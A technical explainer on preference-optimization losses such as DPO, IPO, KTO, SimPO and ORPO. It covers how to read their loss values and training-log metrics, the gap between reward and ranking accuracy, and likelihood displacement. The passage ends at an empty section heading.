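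Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) express the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses as functions of the same reward margin in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO and SLiC each have a target margin.

IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses a squared error to stop the policy from drifting ever further from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) set the target for Δ at 1/(2β), writing τ where Hugging Face's software has β. With β at 0.1, the target is 5 nats and the loss starts at 5², or 25. The conference version, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), multiplies the same expression by τ, so its loss starts at 2.5. A third, rescaled form starts at 1 for any β, but its target is 1/β,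 which is 10 nats here. Two papers that report "IPO with β = 0.1" can therefore differ by a factor of 25 in the starting loss and a factor of 2 in the target.

The IPO loss can rise because the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than the target requires. At Δ = 12 nats, for example, the loss is 49, almost twice its starting value. Disagreement between labels raises the lowest achievable average loss, as it does for DPO. If seven of ten annotators prefer one response, this minimum is 21, at Δ = 2 nats.

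Zero IPO loss means that the policy has moved 5 nats towards the preferred response relative to the reference. Chen and colleagues point out that this may not reverse a wrong ranking. If the reference policy favoured the dispreferred response by 8 nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it by 3.

SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once the margin reaches 1, so pairs beyond that point contribute nothing to training. Hugging Face's version includes the reference policy in the hinge, but the original did not. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) restates the original as a hinge on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, plus a cross-entropy term on responses from the reference model. Without a reference in the hinge, the starting value depends on the pair. For example, if the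 required gap is 1 nat, the hinge loss starts at 0 when the model already favours the preferred response by 10 nats, and at 11 when it favours the other response by 10 nats.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every recorded label as wrong with a small probability ε. The formula is the same as the expected DPO loss when a share ε of annotators disagree, so with ε at 0.1 the lower limit is 0.325, as it was for 90% agreement. But here the developer has built the disagreement into the loss, so even a model that memorises every label cannot get below 0.325. Its loss rises again once the margin passes 2.2, reaching 0.418 at a margin of 4.

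The robust version subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it. Its weights are chosen so that, if a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the average robust loss over the noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss that the policy would have on the correct ones. That ordinary loss is never negative, but the robust loss on a single pair has no lower limit, because the subtracted term grows with the margin. With ε at 0.1 and a margin of 2, the robust loss is −0.123.

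A robust loss that averages below zero over a large training set is therefore a warning that either the labels contain fewer errors than the developer assumed or the policy has fitted the erroneous labels too. In Hugging Face's current documentation, the `label_smoothing` setting applies to the robust loss and one other method, and 0.1 is a typical value for the robust loss. A user who expects a lower limit of 0.325 may see negative numbers.

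### KTO scores one response at a time

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains on single responses, each labelled "desirable" or "undesirable", so a preference pair becomes two examples. The loss compares the response's log-ratio $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence between policy and reference. The sign in the table's formula is positive for desirable responses and negative for undesirable ones. When the policy and reference are the same, both $r$ and $z_0$ are zero and the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

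The starting value of 0.5 depends on an added constant and on the weights given to the two labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues add the constant only to keep the loss from being negative, and without it the same run would start at −0.5 and approach −1. They also allow the two labels to have different weights. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples and gave the remaining ones a weight of 13.33, which makes the average starting loss 1.06.

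A KTO curve can flatten because badly misjudged responses have little influence on training. Under DPO, a badly misjudged pair has close to the maximum influence. Suppose a desirable response has become so improbable that its KTO loss is 0.9975. It then has about 1% of its initial influence, because the logistic function is nearly flat there. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful when the label is wrong, but they acknowledge that it may also keep the policy from learning difficult examples that it needs. If a tenth of the responses were stuck at this loss and the rest had a loss near zero, the average would level off at about 0.1.

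### SimPO and ORPO have no reference policy

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) compares the average log-probabilities per token of the two responses and subtracts a target margin γ. If the two averages are equal, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{\gamma})$, or 1.313 when γ is 1. With the same γ and β at 2, the loss reaches 0.693, the value at which a DPO run starts, only when the preferred response is ahead by the target of γ/β, or 0.5 nats per token.

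ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines imitation and preference learning in one stage. Its first term, $-a_w$, is the ordinary token-level cross-entropy on the preferred response. The second term is λ times a logistic loss on odds:

$$L_{\text{OR}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\ln\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad p_w = e^{a_w},\quad p_l = e^{a_l}$$

In the earlier example with 100-token responses, the reference model had cross-entropies of 1.20 on the preferred response and 1.30 on the dispreferred one. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 30.1% and 27.3%, which give an $L_{\text{OR}}$ of 0.626. With λ at 0.1, a value Ethayarajh and colleagues used when testing ORPO, the total loss is 1.20 + 0.063, or 1.263. About 95% of this is cross-entropy, so an ORPO curve looks much like an SFT curve and has a similar floor.

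The next table applies six losses to the three policies from that example. Policy C lowered the probability of the preferred response the most. The table uses β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO, λ = 0.1 for ORPO, and, for simplicity, a reference point of zero for KTO.

| Loss | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| IPO, 2023 version | 25 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
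| SLiC hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KTO | 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.349 | 0.499 |
| SimPO | 1.171 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| ORPO | 1.263 | 1.201 | 1.301 | 1.853 |

For the same policies, the hinge loss is zero, its minimum, while the IPO loss is nine times its starting value. Only the KTO and ORPO losses differ between policies A and C, because KTO scores each response separately and ORPO includes a cross-entropy term. The other four losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

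### Adding a cross-entropy term to the preference loss

Developers can also add a cross-entropy term to DPO, often to keep the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Hugging Face lets users combine several losses, each with a default weight of 1. One recipe in its documentation gives DPO a weight of 0.8, another preference loss 0.2 and cross-entropy 1.

The added cross-entropy term raises the loss's lower limit as well as its starting value. With a weight of 1 and a cross-entropy of 1.20, the total starts at 1.893. If the preference loss then fell to nearly zero and the cross-entropy did not change, the curve would flatten at about 1.2, and someone expecting a DPO loss would think the run had failed.

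The weight also determines whether damage to the preferred response shows up in the total. With a weight of 1, policy A's total is 1.277, while policy C's is 1.927, higher than at the start. With the weight of 0.1 from NVIDIA's example, the totals are 0.242 and 0.307, both far below the starting value of 0.813, so policy C again looks like a success.

Either part of the loss may also cause the total to fall. A drop of 0.5 could mean that the policy has learned the preferences, or that it has memorised the preferred responses and learned little about what distinguishes them from the rejected ones. Plotting the two parts separately shows which one fell. Hugging Face's software also records the average log-probability of the preferred responses, which shows whether they are becoming more or less likely.

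### Final losses from one set of experiments

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) lists the final training losses of several methods on the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The method it proposes, DMAPO, changes the data rather than the loss. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and three AI evaluators score them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. DMAPO keeps only the responses that score high on all three or low on all three, then trains on them with KTO.

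| Method | Training data | Starting value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10,000 responses | Depends on the model | 1.150 |
| DPO | 10,000 pairs | 0.693 | 0.473 |
| KTO | 20,000 responses | 0.5 | 0.441 |
| ORPO | 10,000 pairs | Depends on the model | 0.413 |
| SimPO | 10,000 pairs | Depends on the model | 1.046 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 responses | 0.5 | 0.037 |

KTO's loss finished lower than DPO's but fell less, by 12% from its starting value compared with 32% for DPO. SimPO's loss of 1.046 is higher than that of an untrained DPO policy, but Yao and colleagues do not give SimPO's β and γ, so readers cannot tell how much it fell. The SimPO model nevertheless scored slightly higher than the DPO model (7.23 compared with 7.08) on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o marks out of ten.

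The ORPO figure is puzzling because it is lower than the SFT loss. ORPO's full loss cannot be lower than its own cross-entropy term, so a total of 0.413 would require a typical probability of at least 66% for each token of the preferred responses. SFT, which trained only on cross-entropy, reached 32%. Yao and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, on 63 held-out responses. The ORPO model's perplexity of 7.79 corresponds to 2.05 nats per token, compared with 1.59 nats for the SFT model. This evidence is indirect because the responses were not in the training data, but it makes a training cross-entropy below 0.413 very unlikely. Yao and colleagues do not specify what the ORPO figure includes. It is probably the odds-ratio term alone, which would start near 0.69. In that case, the full ORPO loss was much higher, and it appears lower than the SFT loss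 only because the figure leaves out most of it.

KTO and DMAPO are the only two methods in the table with the same loss formula, but even their losses are hard to compare because the data differ. DMAPO's filter kept 3.45% of the candidate responses, with average scores out of ten of 9.23 for the desirable ones and 2.42 for the undesirable ones. Labels are easier to learn when the scores are this far apart. Yao and colleagues interpret the loss of 0.037 as evidence that the labels are separable, but caution that it "says nothing by itself about generalization".

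Their other tests also give reason for caution. The DMAPO model had the best overall MT-Bench score of the methods they compared, 7.50, against 7.41 for the original model. But its mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations. When they repeated the procedure on a Llama model, the overall score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

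## Reward margin, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Besides the loss, training software records metrics such as the implicit rewards of both responses, the reward margin and the reward accuracy. Some of these can distinguish policies that have the same loss, and some can be compared between runs whose losses are on different scales. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the preferred response the higher probability. It is usually not logged, and it can be low even when the logged metrics all look good.

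### What the training log records

The table lists the main entries in Hugging Face's log, where "chosen" means the preferred response and "rejected" means the dispreferred one. The last three columns give their values, at β = 0.1, for the three policies that had the same DPO loss of 0.127.

| Log entry | Meaning | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | Average implicit reward of the preferred responses | 0.5 | −0.5 | −6 |
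| `rewards/rejected` | Average implicit reward of the dispreferred responses | −1.5 | −2.5 | −8 |
| `rewards/margins` | Average reward margin | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs with a positive margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| `logps/chosen` | Log-probability of the preferred responses | −115 | −125 | −180 |
| `logps/rejected` | Log-probability of the dispreferred responses | −145 | −155 | −210 |

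Like the loss, the margin and the reward accuracy don't distinguish between these policies, but the separate rewards do. For example, policy C's `rewards/chosen` is −6, which means that the preferred response has become far less likely under that policy.

Hugging Face's documentation describes the `logps` entries as average log-probabilities, which could mean an average over responses or over tokens. The size of the numbers usually shows which is meant. For a 100-token response, a value near −115 is a total and a value near −1.15 is a per-token average. If the entries are totals, subtracting reward/β from the policy's log-probability gives the reference policy's log-probability. For policy A this is −115 − 0.5/0.1, or −120.

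These rewards are scaled differences of log-probabilities, but the word "reward" can mislead people into reading them as grades. A newcomer to DPO asked about them in a Hugging Face forum thread called *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, after the reward had climbed to 15 for the preferred responses and fallen to −35 for the dispreferred ones. The reply gave the definition above. If β was 0.1, the preferred responses had gained 150 nats of log-probability and the dispreferred ones had lost 350.

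A response's implicit reward has an upper limit because its probability cannot exceed 1. A response that starts with a log-probability of −120 nats can gain at most 120 nats, so with β at 0.1 its implicit reward cannot exceed 12. There is no lower limit, so a very large margin usually comes more from the dispreferred response becoming less likely than from the preferred one becoming more likely.

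Another entry, `mean_token_accuracy`, is the share of tokens in the preferred response that match the policy's most probable prediction. It does not measure whether the policy favours that response over the rejected one.

### Loss and reward accuracy

Reward accuracy is the fraction of pairs whose margin is above zero, regardless of how far each margin is from zero. The loss depends on those distances, so accuracy can improve while the loss gets worse, and vice versa.

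| Margins in the dataset | Average margin | Reward accuracy | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs at 0.088 | 0.088 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 80% of pairs at 0.5, 20% at −4 | −0.4 | 80% | 1.18 |
| 10% of pairs at 20, 90% at −0.5 | 1.55 | 10% | 0.88 |

In the first row, the policy has moved in the right direction on every pair, but so slightly that the loss has barely fallen from its starting value of 0.693. In the second, the policy gets four pairs in five right, but the loss is much higher than before training because each badly wrong pair has a loss of about 4 nats. The third row shows that a few extreme pairs can make the average margin large and positive even when the policy gets nine pairs in ten wrong.

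The loss still limits the number of errors. A pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least 0.693, so if the average loss is $L$, at most a share $L/0.693$ of pairs can have such a margin. The final loss of 0.3 in the opening example therefore implies a reward accuracy of at least 57% on the same data. Conversely, a reward accuracy of 80% implies a loss of at least 0.139 but sets no upper limit on it.

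Before the first update, every margin is exactly zero. Hugging Face counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response has the higher reward, so reward accuracy can start at 0% without anything being wrong.

Reward accuracy is more useful than the loss for comparing runs with different values of β. As Mahadik and colleagues point out, multiplying a fixed policy's margins by a positive number does not change which of them are positive. Policies A, B and C had losses of 0.598, 0.127 and 0.00005 at three values of β, but their reward accuracy was 100% throughout.

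A higher reward accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better responses. Mahadik and colleagues found that reward accuracy was informative about benchmark results for the two smallest Qwen3 models they tested, but did not consistently rank the training settings of larger ones. In the earlier *SimPO* paper, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) raised the target margin γ step by step and measured reward accuracy on pairs outside the training data. Reward accuracy kept rising, while the model's win rate, as judged by an AI, first rose and then fell.

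Reward accuracy on the training data can also come from memorised labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with one label each, the policy that memorised every label has a reward accuracy of 100% on the training labels but 58% on new ones. No policy could average more than 70% on new labels. Developers therefore need to measure reward accuracy on held-out pairs, and even there the best possible accuracy may be well below 100%.

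### Changes from the reference and the policy's own probabilities

A positive margin means that training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the dispreferred one. The policy may still give the dispreferred response a higher probability if the reference policy strongly favoured it. The next table shows log-probabilities in nats, with the preferred response first and β at 0.1.

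| Reference policy | Trained policy | Reward margin | DPO loss | Reward accuracy counts it as | Ranking accuracy counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −130, −120 | −127, −123 | 0.6 | 0.437 | Correct | Wrong |
| −130, −120 | −124, −126 | 1.2 | 0.263 | Correct | Correct |
| −120, −130 | −122, −128 | −0.4 | 0.913 | Wrong | Correct |

In the first row, training has removed 6 of the 10 nats by which the reference policy favoured the dispreferred response, but the trained policy is still about 55 times more likely to write that response than the preferred one. In the third row, training has moved the policy in the wrong direction, but not far enough to reverse the correct ranking.

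Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important than reward accuracy in practice, because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference. The two measures can differ widely. Meng and colleagues examined training pairs to which a DPO model gave positive margins, all of which reward accuracy counts as correct, and found that in almost half of them the preferred response had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

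Published comparisons sometimes mix the two measures. *AgenticGen* (2026) uses DPO to train a system that plans and drafts advertising videos, favouring outputs with better business results. It reports that "preference accuracy" rose from 50.18% after SFT to 57.41% after DPO. The first number comes from the SFT policy's own probabilities and the second from the DPO policy's implicit rewards. Implicit rewards would not work for the SFT policy, because a policy compared with itself has a margin of zero on every pair. But because the measures differ, the increase does not show that the DPO policy became more likely to write the better output. Testing that would require scoring both policies by their own probabilities.

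### The loss needed to correct a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues proved exactly how low the loss on a pair must be before the policy ranks it correctly. Let $c$ be the number of nats by which the reference policy favours the dispreferred response:

$$c = \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

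$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\ln\sigma(\beta c)$$

The proof regroups the terms of the margin. Let $d$ be the number of nats by which the trained policy favours the preferred response, so that the ranking is correct when $d \ge 0$ (Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct). The reward margin is then

$$m = \beta\Big[\underbrace{\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}_{d} + \underbrace{\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}_{c}\Big] = \beta(d+c)$$

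Since β is positive, $d \ge 0$ exactly when $m \ge \beta c$. The loss, −ln σ(m), falls as the margin grows, so both conditions hold exactly when the loss is at most −ln σ(βc).

The table gives the required loss for several values of $c$, with β = 0.1. The last column gives the pair's weight in the training update, σ(−m), when its ranking becomes correct.

| Reference policy's gap $c$, in nats | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Weight when the ranking becomes correct |
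|---|---|---|
| −10 (already correct) | 1.313 or less | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.693 or less | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.313 or less | 0.269 |
| 50 | 0.0067 or less | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 or less | 0.000045 |

A gap of 50 nats is only half a nat per token in a 100-token response. To close it, the policy has to keep learning from the pair until the pair's weight has fallen from its initial 0.5 to little more than 1% of that value. By then, other pairs will usually dominate the updates.

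Lowering β raises the permitted loss. With β at 0.01, the loss has to fall only to 0.474 for a gap of 50 nats. But the policy must still shift by 50 nats, and a small β only keeps the weight high for longer during that shift.

The theorem also explains how a run can lower the loss and reach perfect reward accuracy without correcting any rankings. Suppose the reference policy ranks half the pairs correctly by 20 nats and the other half wrongly by 20 nats. Training then gives every pair a reward margin of 1.5, which at a β of 0.1 moves each pair 15 nats toward the correct ranking. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.201 and reward accuracy reaches 100%, but ranking accuracy stays at 50% because the wrongly ranked pairs are still wrong by 5 nats.

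### Experiments on ranking accuracy in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested how often DPO corrects rankings by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, all small by current standards, with three random seeds each. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies, and trained the two smaller models for five epochs and Llama for one. During training, they tracked 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference policy and the current policy ranked them correctly.

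In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues present in detail, the loss fell steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs that the reference policy had already ranked correctly. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that point, when the model was overfitting. They report reproducing their main results with all three models and all seeds, but they trained on only one dataset.

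They also printed some of the pairs. In one of the hardest, a user says they will check reviews of a VPN service. The preferred response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference policy favoured the short reply by 458 nats. With β at 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ for the model to rank the pair correctly, but the average loss on this pair after training was 3.05, well above the starting value. On a pair about holidays in Austria, the reference policy favoured the dispreferred response by only 0.28 nats, and the average loss fell to 0.19.

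*FocalPO* (2025), a later variant of DPO, cites this work to argue for concentrating on pairs that the model already orders correctly. It identifies difficult pairs by their implicit rewards, whereas Chen and colleagues' result concerns the policy's own probabilities, so the two refer to different sets of pairs. A pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly by 50 nats starts DPO training with the same margin and weight as every other pair.

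Chen and colleagues also tested models that other developers had released. The table shows the range for four preference-trained models with about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2 Chat, Gemma IT, Tulu 2 DPO and Zephyr DPO). The first results column is based on comparing the total log-probabilities of the two responses, and the second on comparing the averages per token.

| Dataset | Ranking accuracy, totals | Ranking accuracy, averages per token |
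|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chatbot replies) | 46.1–46.7% | 50.9–52.5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit replies) | 23.1–24.2% | 42.5–45.3% |
| Alpaca Farm (mixed instructions) | 39.1–42.1% | 53.4–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J (synthetic answers) | 75.4–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |

Except on the synthetic dataset, every result is below 60%, and many are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Preference training seems to have made little difference. On HH-RLHF, Zephyr scored 46.2% after SFT and 46.5% after DPO, while Tulu 2 went from 46.7% to 46.1%. With samples of 1,000 pairs, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

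### Why response length distorts ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy below 50% can reflect response length rather than a preference for bad answers in these models. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, and annotators tend to choose the longer response. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens at an average of −1.0 nats, and the dispreferred one has 100 tokens at an average of −1.3. The policy predicts the preferred response better per token, but its total is 70 nats lower (−200 against −130), so ranking accuracy based on totals counts the pair as wrong.

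The VPN example shows why such a result can be a poor guide to what a model writes. A policy might answer "You're welcome." 1% of the time and write a helpful paragraph, worded differently each time, the other 99%. The short reply has a log-probability of −4.6. Any particular paragraph of 150 tokens, at a typical −1.2 nats per token, has a log-probability of −180. The policy therefore ranks the pair wrongly by about 175 nats, whichever paragraph the dataset contains, even though users almost always receive a helpful paragraph.

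Averaging over tokens removes much of this effect, and it raised the scores on Reddit replies by about 20 percentage points. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on the averaged measure may not reflect the model's behaviour either, because models generate text from the ordinary probabilities and no one knows how to sample from length-normalised ones.

Chen and colleagues write that they "do not advocate for ranking accuracy as a metric of model quality", and use it to study what preference training does to the model. A policy could achieve a high ranking accuracy by learning to classify existing responses well without being able to write good ones, and in their experiments ranking accuracy and win rate eventually moved in opposite directions. A low ranking accuracy is good evidence that the loss has not done what people often assume it does, but much weaker evidence that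 the model is bad.

### Pairs that even a perfect policy would rank wrongly

Some wrong rankings would remain even if training were perfect. Under the formula given earlier, the ideal policy shifts the log-probability gap by $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ nats, where α is the share of annotators who prefer $y_w$. It ranks the pair correctly only if this shift exceeds $c$. With β at 0.1, the shift is 8.5 nats at 70% agreement and 22 nats at 90%. If $c$ is 50 nats, agreement must be above 99.3%. When annotators disagree about a pair and $c$ is large, a policy that ranks the pair correctly has therefore moved further from the reference than is optimal under the RLHF objective.

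Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate the best possible ranking accuracy on Alpaca Farm, which has several human votes for each pair. For the four released models, the median estimate over a range of β values was between 93% and 99% when they compared total log-probabilities, while the actual accuracies were 40% to 42%. The estimates are probably too high, because the calculation assumed that 99.9% of people would agree whenever all four raters did. If only 80% of people preferred a response, four raters would still all choose it about 41% of the time. At a β of 0.1, assuming 99.9% instead of 80% raises the gap that an ideal policy could overcome from 14 nats to 69.

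Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revisited the problem in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, using a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They call a positive margin combined with a wrong ranking the "undesirable solution space". They calculated that with β at 0.1, even the ideal RLHF policy would rank 45.5% of their pairs wrongly.

The 45.5% figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. In Yang and colleagues' data, the average reward difference moves the ideal policy by only 0.20 nats, which corresponds to a difference of 0.02 in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this would mean annotators were split almost evenly, at 50.5% to 49.5%. The reference policy's own gaps have a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, so the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly. If every pair had 90% agreement and the gaps followed a normal distribution, the figure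 would be about 28%, which is still large but makes the problem look less severe.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO and RLHF have different objectives on these pairs. The DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards the preferred response, while the ideal RLHF policy stops before the ranking is correct. But when each pair has only one label, the DPO loss has no finite minimum on correctly ranked pairs either. If the data contain the true share of annotators who prefer each response, Chen and colleagues' formula gives both methods the same ideal policy, including its wrong rankings. The difference seems to come from having one label per pair rather than from a poor reference policy.

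Their training experiment provides more direct evidence. They fine-tuned Llama on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset to create poor reference policies, which ranked between 53% and 60% of the pairs wrongly. They then applied DPO to the remaining data. The share of pairs with a positive margin and a wrong ranking started at zero, since no pair has a positive margin before training. It rose as margins became positive, then fell as some of the rankings became correct. Many other pairs came close to a correct ranking but did not reach it.

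Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fading training signal. That explanation fits pairs with large gaps but is less convincing for small ones. A pair with a gap of 10 nats still has more than half its original weight when its ranking becomes correct, and nothing in the DPO loss changes at that point. Their proposed alternative adds a required margin, which keeps the weights higher, and it left far fewer pairs wrongly ranked. It also had higher win rates with AI judges, but because it changes the weight of every pair, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of correcting rankings.

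## Why the preferred response can become less likely while the loss falls

Policies A, B and C had the same DPO loss because adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. The preferred response can therefore become less likely without raising the loss. This does not explain why it often does become less likely, even though the update for every pair includes a push to make it more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall likelihood displacement, traced it to similarity between the two responses in a pair, and showed that it can make a model less safe.

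### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Likelihood displacement has occurred on a dataset $D$ if training has lowered the preference loss and

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y_w\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

The same comparison applies to a single pair. If training started from the reference policy, the average log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen exactly when their average implicit reward is negative. The training log records this average reward as `rewards/chosen`.

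Because probabilities add up to 1, any probability the preferred response loses must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this shift benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. If the preferred answer to a question about Australia's capital is "It's Canberra", a shift towards "The capital is Canberra" is benign, and a shift towards "It's Sydney" is catastrophic. The log-probabilities of the training pair could be identical in both cases, so a developer has to read the model's responses to tell which has happened.

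For long responses, the probability of one exact text hardly matters. A response with a log-probability of −120 nats has a probability of about $10^{-52}$, so users would not notice if it became even rarer. The change would become noticeable if the same update also lowered the probability of thousands of similar responses, such as most of the ways a model refuses a request.

### How a pair can lower its own preferred response

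Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each response fastest. A small step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. The resulting changes are proportional to:

$$\Delta\ln\pi(y_w) \propto g_w\cdot g_w - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\ln\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - g_l\cdot g_l$$

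Subtracting the second change from the first gives $|g_w-g_l|^2$, which is never negative, so the step does not shrink the pair's own reward margin. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is greater than $g_w\cdot g_w$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is larger.

For example, let $g_w$ be (1, 0) and $g_l$ be (2, 1). The step goes along $g_w - g_l$, which is (−1, −1). It changes the preferred log-probability by −1 and the dispreferred one by −3, in arbitrary units. The margin grows by 2, so the loss falls, even though both responses become less likely.

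Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured how often gradients overlap in this way. They used Llama 3 8B after SFT and test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI judge scored responses from several models. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive in 71.4% of pairs, which means that raising or lowering the probability of one response tends to move the other in the same direction. They attribute this to the responses' similar content. In one pair, the only difference was that the preferred response called Dan "the protagonist" before mentioning that he took a coke from the cooler. A positive product is not enough to make the preferred response less likely, which happens only when the product exceeds $g_w\cdot g_w$.

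### A single-token example: from "No" to "Yes"

The mechanism is easiest to follow when each response is a single token. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called an unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding and the hidden state. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

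Suppose we train a model to answer "No" rather than "Never". The gradient of the log-probability difference with respect to the hidden state is the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". Training moves the hidden state in that direction, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive dot product with the direction and lowers the logit of every token whose dot product is negative.

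This example uses invented unembeddings with two coordinates. The first runs from negative to positive answers, and the second is higher for plain words than for emphatic ones. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1), because "No" is both less negative and plainer. Its dot product with "No" is 0, with "Never" −2 and with "Yes" +2. Moving the hidden state in this direction therefore raises the logit of "Yes" but leaves the logit of "No" unchanged. The table shows two steps of this size, with β at 0.1 and the unembeddings held fixed.

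| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.693 |
| After one step | 53% | 0.4% | 46% | 0.598 |
| After two steps | 13% | 0.01% | 87% | 0.513 |

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token indicating whether it agreed. After an epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest during training.

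| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "Yes" |

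The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. The largest drop, in the last row, was benign because the probability went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Gemma's drop was much smaller, but some of the probability went to the opposite answer. The catastrophic cases arose when the two training tokens had similar meanings.

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the number of tokens per response or the preceding SFT. None of these can be necessary, since displacement occurred with a single training example and one-token responses, and Razin and colleagues found similar results in models without SFT. Displacement also occurred when IPO replaced DPO.

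### Longer responses and the CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden states along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - H_w\cdot H_w$$

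This has the same form as the gradient condition above, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. The derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable and covers only the immediate effect of a small update, so experiments are needed to test whether the score works in practice.

To test it, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the low-scoring groups. The groups ranked in the same order for every model tested. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement. Two responses can therefore differ in wording and still be similar as measured by the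 score.

Length also affects the score. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100², or +5,000. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Real hidden states vary, but for Llama 3 8B more than 99% of the inner products between responses were positive, and pairs with long dispreferred responses tended to score high. Razin and colleagues therefore also defined a version that divides by length, which they used in their safety experiment.

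### Effects of the other pairs in the dataset

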